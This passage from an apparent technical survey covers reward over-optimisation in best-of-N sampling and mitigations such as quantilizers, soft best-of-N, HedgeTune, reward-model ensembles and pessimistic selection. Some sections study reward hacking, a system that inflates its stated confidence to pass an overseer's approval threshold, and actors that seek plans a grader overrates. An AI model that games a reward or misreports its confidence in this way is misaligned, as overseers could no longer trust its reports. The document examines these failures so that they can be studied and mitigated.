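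The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. On a single line, the most efficient plan keeps values in order, matching the lowest with the lowest and the highest with the highest. The resulting map gives the quantiles of the target distribution. A neural network learns to produce a separate map for each partial solution from the process reward model's internal activity.

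The full curve also improves the sampling rule. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so for C = 0.95 the simple rule gives 5 attempts. But in half the cases p is 0.1, and five attempts would usually all fail. Averaging the chance of failure over both possibilities gives 22 attempts.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with the original scores and with their own version of quantile regression. The table shows the average change in Brier score across six language models. Negative numbers are improvements.

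| Process reward model | Problems | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH | −44% | −25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | −66% | −47% |
| ReasonEval-7B | MATH | −18% | −21% |
| ReasonEval-7B | AIME | −44% | −36% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | MATH | −6% | +16% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | AIME | +52% | +62% |

Both methods learned only from MATH problems. With Math-Shepherd, they made calibration on AIME much worse, so a correction learned on familiar problems can do harm under input shift. Even with the Qwen model, where the method worked best, the correction only lowered the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.77 to 0.42. The MATH results are probably somewhat too favourable because they include problems used to train the correction.

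The comparison also does not establish that optimal transport is better than the earlier method, quantile regression. For their quantile regression, Ma and colleagues added a single new layer on top of the process reward model, while Park and colleagues also adjusted weights inside the model and reported an ECE of 0.07 for the same pair on AIME. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, however, because their uncorrected errors also differ.

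### Calibrating rewards during training

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense. Its calibrated reward for an answer is the quantile of the answer's score among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so an answer with a calibrated reward of 0.9 may still be wrong. Converting scores to quantiles keeps their order, so it cannot change which answer best-of-N picks from a fixed language model's samples.

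Converting scores to quantiles matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward affects how strongly training favours an answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). If β = 1 and one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. If it is 2 higher, the factor is about 7.4. The reward model therefore has more influence on prompts where it happens to spread its scores widely. Quantiles put every prompt on the same scale.

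Balashankar and colleagues found that raw scores needed this correction. They plotted the scores of 100 answers to each of 10 prompts against their ranks, and the relationship varied from prompt to prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the reference model and use them to convert scores into quantiles.
2. Transform each quantile u to suit the search that will follow. For best-of-4 they use exp(10u), which gives most of the reward to answers near the top.
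3. Train the language model on the transformed reward with a KL penalty.

The second step is meant to train a model whose best answer out of four is good, even if its typical answer is not. When both the trained model and the reference model used best-of-4, the trained model beat the reference up to 3% more often on helpfulness and up to 8% more often on summarisation than a model trained with the best competing method did. A larger model judged the answers, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

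The transformation relies on the reward model's ranking and gives extra weight to the highest quantiles, so if the top scores are misleading, it could reinforce the flawed answers that best-of-N tends to select. A quantile estimated from 100 answers is also imprecise. The paper's bound puts the error below 0.14 with 95% probability, which is too coarse to isolate a problem in the top 1%.

### Selection and stated confidence

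Many systems also output a confidence level for their own answers, and an overseer may approve an action only if that level reaches a threshold. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system gains from approval.

Let p be the true probability of success, r the stated confidence and r₀ the threshold. The system loses w(r − p)² for inaccurate confidence and gains a bonus b if the overseer approves. When p is below r₀, exaggerating just enough to reach the threshold pays if

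b > w(r₀ − p)²

With p = 0.5 and r₀ = 0.7, any bonus above 0.04w is enough. A system faces a trilemma when some of the most helpful actions have a chance of success below the threshold. It cannot always choose the most helpful action, state its true chance of success and still get approval every time. It can achieve any two of these if a safer action is available for every task.

Here, calibration has to hold for each task separately. A system that always stated its average success rate would have an ECE of zero, like the constant scores in the first table, and might pass the threshold every time. Its stated confidence would not help the overseer decide which actions to approve.

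For best-of-N, Lovén and colleagues prove that selection can make overconfidence worse. They consider a single task with p below the threshold and make three assumptions:

- The reward model never gives two answers the same score.
- Some answers state enough confidence to pass the threshold.
- Among those answers, one that states higher confidence never gets a lower score.

Suppose p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, and the stated confidence is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 equally often. The average squared gap between confidence and p is 0.097 for a single answer. Under the third assumption, best-of-2 raises it to 0.123, and it approaches 0.16 as N grows, because the search almost always returns an answer with a stated confidence of 0.9.

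The proof depends mainly on the third assumption. A general tendency for confident answers to score higher is not enough, as the researchers point out. The proof also keeps p fixed, but a useful search returns correct answers more often than a single draw does, which would justify some of the additional confidence.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. It measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens, because in an earlier version that asked for confidence in words, 93% of the selected answers came with a stated confidence of 100%. The selection rule used the answer key to reward accurate confidence, and in some runs it added a bonus for passing the threshold.

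Without the bonus, best-of-32 cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest bonus, the score was about 0.39, 41% worse than without the bonus but still better than a single draw. On hard tasks with a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single draws. Choosing at random among the candidates did not produce this cluster. The main findings held for two other language models.

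The experiment therefore supports only the claim that selection harms calibration when it rewards confidence itself. A reward model might do this if it learned from people who prefer confident answers. Lovén and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the system that benefits from approval should not also supply the confidence. For best-of-N, a developer could grade a sample of the answers selected at the budget in use and report how often they are correct, instead of reusing a score that may have helped get the answer selected.

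## Choosing how hard to search

A developer who cannot correct a flawed score can still limit how much it influences the choice of answer. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates (a smaller N). Other methods draw many candidates but do not always return the one with the highest score. All of these limits also lose some of the score's benefit where it is right.

### What a small N guarantees

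As described earlier, if the reference model writes a certain kind of answer with probability P, best-of-N returns it with probability at most N × P. If one in a million of the reference model's answers would be a disaster, the risk of returning one stays below one in a thousand at N = 1,000. This holds however poor the reward model is, even if it ranks the disasters first.

The bound covers any method that returns one of N independent draws, including a search that stops at the first program to pass a test suite. It does not cover an agent that reads the test results before trying again, because its later attempts no longer come from the same distribution.

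P is hard to estimate. If a developer inspects 3,000 answers and finds no disasters, P could still be as high as 0.001 (at 95% confidence). At N = 1,000 the bound is then 1, which rules out nothing. Showing that P is below one in a million takes about three million answers with no disasters.

The expected number of disasters also grows with the number of questions. If each draw has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a billion questions would lead to about 1,000 disasters with single draws and up to a million at N = 1,000.

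### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit AI safety organisation, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the danger with the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works in three steps:

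1. Choose a fraction q, such as 0.1.
2. Rank all possible answers by score, and keep the top-scored ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference model's output.
3. Return one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the reference model.

Each answer that remains becomes 1/q times as likely. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a single draw. With q = 0.1, an average harm of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.01. No other method with the same limit has a higher average score, because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the limit allows.

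Best-of-N has the same limit when N = 1/q, but it favours the highest scores, while a quantilizer treats the whole top fraction equally. The table compares them in the earlier example, where the average true reward is 0.5 in the lower half of the scores, 0.8 from there to the 98th percentile, and 0.2 in the top 2%.

| Most that an answer's probability can grow | Quantilizer | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
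| 2 times | 0.776 | 0.701 |
| 4 times | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| 10 times | 0.680 | 0.690 |
| 50 times | 0.200 | 0.419 |

At the smaller limits, both methods return answers from the bad region about equally often, but the quantilizer never returns an answer from the lower half. At a limit of 50 times, the quantilizer's top fraction is exactly the bad region.

Software cannot rank every possible answer, but it can draw M answers and return one of the top k at random. Each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than M/k times as likely as it is in a single draw. In the example, drawing 64 answers and choosing at random from the top 32 gives an average true reward of 0.761, compared with 0.365 for best-of-64.

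One objection to quantilizers is that the harm bound fails if hidden harms and hidden benefits can cancel out. Suppose half of the answers do 0.5 units of harm that the score ignores, and the other half do 0.5 units of good. The average harm is zero, so the bound is also zero. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 0.5 units of harm every time.

Repeated use also weakens the limit. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each with a limit of 4, a particular sequence of choices can become 4^10 (about a million) times as likely. Applying the limit once to complete plans avoids this, but the system then has to draw and score each plan in full.

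The limit also restricts excellent answers as much as disastrous ones, so a quantilizer strict enough to be safe may be too weak for the hardest tasks. The method doesn't determine q either. To choose the best q, a developer needs to know where in the ranking the score becomes unreliable, and they need the same information to choose N.

### Soft best-of-N

Khalaf and colleagues study a gentler form of selection called soft best-of-N, which four of the five researchers had introduced in earlier work. It replaces the last step of best-of-N with a weighted random choice:

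1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of e^(λ × score), where λ is zero or more.
3. Return one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

With λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

In the earlier question about the number of days between two dates, the reward model scored the two correct answers 0.81 and 0.78 and the two wrong ones 0.62 and 0.35. With these scores, best-of-4 returns a correct answer, while soft best-of-4 with λ = 5 does so 79% of the time. With the earlier mistaken score of 0.90, best-of-4 returns a wrong answer, while soft best-of-4 still returns a correct one 53% of the time.

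For scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N makes an answer at most e^λ times as likely as under ordinary sampling, because each candidate's weight is between 1 and e^λ. With λ = 2, the limit is about 7.4. This limit doesn't depend on N, so a developer can draw more candidates without raising it.

Unlike best-of-N, this method depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Converting the scores to quantiles first removes the dependence on size.

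### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with only one, μ, which they call Best-of-Poisson:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ. (This distribution describes, for example, how many calls arrive in an hour if they come independently at a steady rate.)
2. Add 1, so that there is always at least one answer, and use the result as N.
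3. Run ordinary best-of-N.

The average number of answers is μ + 1, and selection can raise any answer's probability by at most that same factor. Because μ doesn't have to be a whole number, a developer can set the strength of selection more finely than with a fixed N.

Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the exponentially reweighted distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. That distribution gives the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence from the reference model, but no one can compute it directly because that would mean adding up the weights of all possible answers. Khalaf and colleagues show that, with scores converted to quantiles, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average score with at most 0.007 nats more divergence.

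That improvement is small because ordinary best-of-N is already close to the ideal. By the same measure, best-of-N uses about 0.02 nats more than the ideal at N = 2, 3 or 4, and the gap is smaller at larger N. Both results concern only the proxy reward.

### HedgeTune

All these methods need a setting, and HedgeTune is the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding it. It uses true rewards once, before deployment. After that, the system runs on the proxy reward alone. For best-of-N the procedure has four steps:

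1. Collect a set of answers and obtain both a score and a true reward for each.
2. Convert the scores to quantiles. The data then give an estimate of the reward curve Q(u).
3. For a trial value of N, calculate how fast the average true reward would change if N increased slightly.
4. Adjust N until this rate is zero, then round to a whole number.

The rate in the third step comes from differentiating the density of the chosen quantile, N u^(N−1), with respect to N. At the peak budget,

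∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

In the running example, the average true reward is 0.2 + 0.6 (0.98^N) − 0.3 (0.5^N), and the condition becomes

0.3 × 0.693 × 0.5^N = 0.6 × 0.0202 × 0.98^N

The left side is the gain from leaving the lower half of the scores, and the right side is the loss from entering the bad region. Rearranging gives 1.96^N = 17.15, so N = 4.2, which rounds to 4. The earlier calculation, which added one answer at a time, gave the same peak budget.

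Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on an artificial curve where the true reward is highest near the 92nd percentile of scores. If the best possible answer has a true reward of 1, the average for best-of-N rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to a peak of 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at N = 80. HedgeTune located this peak correctly.

The procedure can go wrong when the true reward changes direction more than once. In the earlier example, where one answer in 10,000 is correct and outscores even the flawed ones, the rate of change is also zero near N = 450, where the average true reward is lowest, so a search for a zero could stop there. It is safer to calculate the average true reward at every budget the data allow and choose the budget where it is highest, as Gui and colleagues do.

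For soft best-of-N, the rate of change is zero when higher-scored candidates in a set are no longer better on average, weighting each candidate by its chance of being returned. Khalaf and colleagues found this condition numerically unstable to solve, and their single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-N. The alternative is to try a range of values for λ.

The next table shows what each method achieves in the running example.

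| Method | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.638 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.365 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.735 |
| Best-of-Poisson with 4.9 draws on average | 0.723 |
| Soft best-of-64 on quantiles, λ = 5 | 0.72 |
| Random choice from the top 32 of 64 | 0.761 |

Best-of-Poisson does slightly worse than best-of-4 even at its best setting, because it sometimes draws only one or two answers. The random choice from the top 32 does best here because most of the upper half of this reward curve is equally good. The right amount of caution depends on the curve. If the true reward instead rose steadily from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest, best-of-64 would average 0.985 and the random choice only 0.746.

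### Tests against known true rewards

In a simulated test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true rewards. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where they reversed the order. They counted a search as successful if the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one.

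Best-of-N became more successful and then less so as N grew. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best λ did about 10% better than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

This error is mild because, with the reversal defined this way, the answers with the highest proxy scores are still better than most others. A reward model that gave its top scores to bad answers would do much more damage, so a well-chosen limit would help more.

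The second test used trained reward models. The language model was Pythia 1.4B, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true rewards. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with clean labels or with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. They repeated each training run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million answers.

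The true reward fell more clearly when the proxy was trained on noisy labels or less data. In those cases, soft best-of-N with a suitable λ reached the same peak as best-of-N, and its true reward then stayed almost level as N grew. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and for these the best setting was N = 1 or λ = 0, both of which ignore the proxy's score.

Khalaf and colleagues could obtain ten million true rewards only because a model supplied them. They also do not report checking the chosen settings on separate prompts, so their results show how well a limit can work when the developer knows the whole curve. With few labels, the chosen setting will often miss the peak.

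### A budget cap tested on separate data

Gui and colleagues did test their limit on separate data. They used the survey described earlier, with 65 pairs of task and reward model and 32 answers to each prompt. For each pair they did the following:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, calculate the tail excess of the four top-scored answers.
3. If it is negative, set a cap equal to the budget that worked best on that half, choosing from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise, keep N = 32.
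4. Measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

They compared the cap with soft best-of-N, which used all 32 answers, converted the scores to quantiles and chose λ on the same half of the data. The table gives the gain over best-of-32 in the share of correct answers.

| Method | All 65 pairs | The six pairs with misleading top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | +0.0085 | +0.0924 |
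| Soft best-of-N | +0.0068 | +0.0916 |

On the six risky pairs, both methods gave about nine more correct programs per 100 problems. Nearly all of the cap's overall gain came from these pairs, since it left most of the others at N = 32. The two methods performed almost equally well, and Gui and colleagues do not claim that the cap is better. The cap uses less compute because it draws fewer answers.

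The largest gains came with InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B, for which the peak budget was 1. In such cases the cap helps by showing that the developer should stop using the reward model for that task.

The researchers also tested how well the tail excess predicts whether a cap will help. Treating the two halves separately gave 130 cases, and the cap brought a statistically clear gain in nine of them. If we pick one of these nine and one of the others at random, the tail excess ranks the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy does so 97.2% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The tail excess adds information about which budgets are at risk.

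As a check, the researchers included a deliberately shallow rule that rewards long answers. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, and a cap clearly improved results on three of them.

### Labels, prompts and the size of the pool

A developer needs labelled answers to choose a budget this way. The survey used about 16,000 for each task, which was practical because programs could check the answers.

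Fewer labels can be enough if the developer is interested only in best-of-N. If the software draws 256 answers to a prompt one at a time, on average only about six will score higher than every earlier answer, counting the first. Those six are the only answers the search would have returned at any budget from 1 to 256, so only they need labels. The result for one prompt is noisier than an estimate from all 256 labels, so this method needs more prompts.

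A single search budget can also be the best on average but suit few individual prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are like the first example of over-optimisation, where 1% of answers are flawed but get the highest scores. Best-of-6 works best on these. On the other half, 1% of answers are correct and always score highest, so more search always helps.

| N | Prompts with flawed top answers | Prompts with rare correct answers | Average |
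|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Raising N from 6 to 256 makes the answers much worse for half of the prompts and much better for the other half, so the average hardly changes. A developer who looks only at the average would miss both effects. Using N = 6 for the first group and N = 256 for the second would give an average of 0.92, but the system would have to tell the two groups apart in advance.

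Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the answer pool, because small searches cannot reveal a flaw that appears only among the very highest scores. A developer who wants to use N = 1,000 needs at least 1,000 answers per prompt to test it.

### Should a system choose plans by a grader's score?

All these methods assume that maximising a score is acceptable in moderation. Turner (2022), in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, argues that developers should not build advanced AI systems whose goal is a high score from a grader. The argument has four premises:

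1. In the design Turner criticises, an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor's goal is to find the plan with the highest score.
2. The number of possible plans is enormous, and any realistic grader will badly overrate some of them.
3. An actor that wants high scores has as much reason to look for overrated plans as for good ones, and a more capable actor will find more of them.
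4. Developers will not manage to build a grader that can withstand an actor of similar ability. Turner is about 95% confident of this, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

Turner concludes that an AI system should value the intended outcome itself. He compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and so gains from fooling her, with a child who wants to work hard. The second child can still make mistakes. He might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. But he doesn't want to seek out such mistakes.

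Turner accepts some uses of scores. A person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best is not a "grader-optimizer" in his sense, because the person is aiming for a good result rather than a high rating. Ordinary best-of-N is a weak case of what he describes, because the language model that writes the answers need not be optimising for the reward model's score, and the selection can make a misleading answer at most N times as likely. The third premise becomes more relevant if developers have also trained the language model to get high scores from the same reward model.

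In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that strong selection for almost the right thing can end badly. But he replied that the alternative has the same problem, because developers who try to give a system good values may instil slightly wrong ones. For instance, a child might come to value challenging work and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. If developers reward a system for making diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, the system may learn to value the pictures.

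Shah also disputed the fourth premise. He thought an imperfect grader would suffice if this particular actor could not exploit its errors. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

Turner answered that the grader design is harder to get right and fails even if everything goes to plan. An actor that perfectly pursues a grader's scores aims for high scores rather than diamonds, even if the grader was meant to measure diamonds. A system that values diamonds makes diamonds, and small flaws in its values need not be disastrous, because it is not searching for ways to exploit them. Shah replied that wrong values would steer the system's planning just as forcefully as a wrong score.

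The disagreement is mainly about whether developers can instil a value more reliably than they can build a grader, and neither side offered experiments to settle it. Shah also pointed out that considering only two or three plans does not make a system safe, because the danger depends on how the system came up with them. This applies directly to best-of-N. The N × P bound has the same weakness, because if the language model already tends to propose plans that exploit the grader's flaws, P is large and even a small N gives little protection.

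## Discounting scores that cannot be trusted

A smaller N weakens the influence of every score, including the accurate ones. Pessimism instead lowers a score, or the chance of selecting an answer, where the score is uncertain.

Suppose the diner from the first section finds one restaurant with an average rating of 4.9 from three reviews and another with 4.7 from 900 reviews. Sorting by rating puts the first on top, but three reviews could easily all come from the owner's friends. A cautious diner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each rating before comparing them, and picks the second:

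pessimistic score = score − c × uncertainty

The number c sets how cautious the method is. If every candidate's score were equally uncertain, the subtraction would leave their order unchanged and best-of-N would return the same answer. The method helps only if the uncertainty is larger where the score is too high. An ordinary reward model gives a single number with no indication of its reliability, so developers have to estimate the uncertainty another way.

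### Disagreement between reward models

One option is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five on the same data, varying only the random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to two made-up answers.

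| Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.68 from all five | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The plain average prefers the first answer, which two of the models may have overrated. The other two rules prefer the second.

The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge and budgets up to N = 12,500. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels. With reward models of 44 million parameters, they saw no over-optimisation under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but they did see it under the plain average when the labels were noisy. At the largest budget, the ensembles' gold scores exceeded those of single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using a smaller N with a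 single reward model might have closed part of that gap.

An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share. If each of five models overrates 1% of answers, independently and at random, all five will overrate the same answer only once in ten billion cases. But if they learned the same mistake from the same data, all five will overrate the same 1%, and even the lowest of their scores for those answers will be too high. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) describes this limit.

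Ensembles also take a lot of compute, because a developer has to train and run several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for uncertainty estimates that work with a single reward model. BetaPRM, a more recent example of that approach, predicts how reliable its own scores are.

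Taking the lowest score can also be too cautious. Suppose the training data are consistent with three reward functions, each of which rejects a different one of three candidates and accepts the other two. The lowest plausible reward is then 0 for every candidate, so the rule cannot choose between them, although at least two are good. An alternative is to compare candidates with each other instead of scoring them one at a time. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) propose a method that learns to compare answers in pairs and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

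### Caution: penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty by how unfamiliar an answer looks. Their method, called caution, has four steps:

1. Take a trained reward model and record the activity of one of its internal layers for each answer. This activity is a list of numbers that the reward model computes on the way to its score.
2. Have the language model answer a set of training questions, and train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers for its answers.
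3. At inference time, measure the predictor's squared error on each candidate.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the candidate's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so a large error suggests that an answer is unusual. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same signal with the opposite sign. In a technique called curiosity, an agent gets extra reward for reaching situations where a predictor's error is large, which encourages it to explore.

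Training the predictor requires questions but no correct answers or human ratings. At inference time, the penalty takes about as much compute as the score.

The main experiment used the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model OASST, with budgets up to N = 512. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school problems from GSM8K. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best budget and at N = 512.

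| Candidates ranked by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. By these figures, accuracy with the penalty still ended 1.5 points below its peak, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N.

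Accuracy depends on the weight given to the penalty. In another GSM8K test, the weight ranged from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with a weight of 0 to 76.0% with 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.8, then fell to 79.8% with 1.

The predictor's training target and size also mattered. When it learned to imitate a random network instead of the reward model's internal activity, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors imitated the reward model more closely but gave slightly worse results, between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones. Yu, Wu and Block explain that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the activity for unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies them.

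### When the penalty works better alone

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, ranking answers by the penalty alone, which selects the most familiar-looking answer, worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model's quality score.

Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the reward model was less reliable on harder problems and favoured answers that only looked good, which would explain why dropping the score helped. These two results are not evidence that the penalty can separate reliable scores from unreliable ones, because the winning method used none of them. A developer with some labelled answers could have found the same problem and stopped using the reward model for these tasks. The budget cap of Gui and colleagues has the same effect when the peak budget is 1.

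Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompt asked the model to put its final number after a particular marker. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave first place out of 1,000 to a long, wrong answer that lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. If the grading program relies on the marker to find the result, preferring familiar formats would raise measured accuracy even if the reasoning were no better.

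Preferring familiar answers can also hurt accuracy on hard problems. If the language model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its typical answer is wrong. The main reason to draw 64 answers is to find one of the rare correct ones, which a strong penalty on unusual answers could discard. Majority voting has the same weakness, but it needs neither a reward model nor a predictor, so it is a natural baseline for the penalty alone.

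*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, MBR-BoN. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which is common in machine translation, chooses the candidate most similar on average to all the others. MBR-BoN combines this similarity with the reward model's score, so a high-scoring answer that resembles none of the other candidates is less likely to be chosen.

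The method needs no extra training, but it compares every pair of candidates, which means 2,016 comparisons at N = 64 and 130,816 at N = 512. Yu, Wu and Block call this impractical even for moderate N. How long it takes depends on the kind of comparison. Measuring the distance between two stored lists of numbers is very fast, but running a neural network on every pair of texts is slow.

### InferenceTimePessimism

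Huang and colleagues change the selection rule, not the scores. They start from the error limit derived earlier. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on typical answers is e, and selection multiplies an answer's probability by a factor w. The average error among selected answers is then at most e times the square root of the average of w². Keeping the average of w² small therefore limits the average error, even if nobody knows which scores are wrong.

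Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, does this with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which they define as half the average of (w − 1)². It looks for the factors w that maximise

average score − β × chi-squared divergence

A larger β means more caution. Increasing w slightly for one answer gains that answer's score and costs β(w − 1). At the best solution, the gain minus the cost is the same for every answer that the search might return, so w rises in a straight line with the score:

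w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The cut-off λ (unrelated to the λ in soft best-of-N) is set so that w averages 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If four equally likely answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, their average score is 0.55. With β = 0.5, the average of w is 1 when (0.55 − λ)/0.5 = 1, so λ = 0.05. With β = 0.2, the same calculation would give the lowest-scored answer a negative w, so that answer drops out and the other three determine λ.

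| β | λ | Chance of selecting 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Average score | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 1.16 e |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.58 e |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 e |

As β falls, the average score rises and so does the possible error. With β = 0.1, the rule always takes the top answer.

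These are the probabilities that the algorithm aims for. It approximates them by rejection sampling:

1. Draw N answers, score them and use the scores to calculate λ.
2. Draw another N answers and consider them one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ), or zero if its score is below λ.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If the algorithm accepts none, return one further draw without looking at its score.

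With β = 0.5, the algorithm always accepts an answer that scores 1.0 and accepts one that scores 0.6 about 58% of the time. If N is 4 and the second set comes from the same four equally likely answers, it rejects every answer about 5% of the time with β = 0.5 and 20% of the time with β = 0.2. With many more draws, this almost never happens. Huang and colleagues used the same answers for both stages in their experiments. In their main comparison, they returned the best-of-N choice when the algorithm accepted nothing.

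For scores between 0 and 1, the target rule makes no answer more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as in a single draw. With β = 0.1, the limit is 11. A KL penalty of the same strength gives exponential weights, which can favour one answer over another by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The lower limit also makes rejection sampling practical, because the number of draws needed grows roughly with 1/β instead of e^(1/β).

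### A guarantee that does not worsen with N

For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant multiple of

e√C + βC + e²/β

where C is the coverage coefficient. The second term is the cost of too much caution, and the third is the cost of too little. At β = e/√C, all three terms equal e√C. Apart from the constant, this matches the smallest regret that any method can guarantee in the worst case.

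For C = 20 and e = 0.01, the best β is about 0.002. With the unknown constant set to 1, the more cautious algorithm's bound totals 0.13, compared with 0.40 for best-of-N at its best N. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, best-of-N has a stronger guarantee of 0.11 at the same values, so the theory predicts no real advantage for the more cautious algorithm on those tasks. That algorithm also needs more draws, roughly in proportion to 1/e, while the best N for best-of-N grows as 1/e^(2/3).

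N does not appear in the bound, so drawing more answers cannot weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that actual performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound, but it cannot fall below the guaranteed level.

The developer still has to choose β, but the ideal value depends on C and e, which are usually unknown. The running example, with its bad region in the top 2% of scores, shows the effect of a poor choice. The table uses quantiles as scores and assumes unlimited draws.

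| β | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.701 |
| 0.125 | 0.753 |
| 0.01 | 0.642 |
| 0.001 | 0.383 |

In this example, Best-of-N falls to 0.2 as N grows. InferenceTimePessimism settles at a fixed level, but with β = 0.001 that level is well below the 0.638 of a single draw. A developer needs labelled answers to choose β well, just as they do to choose N.

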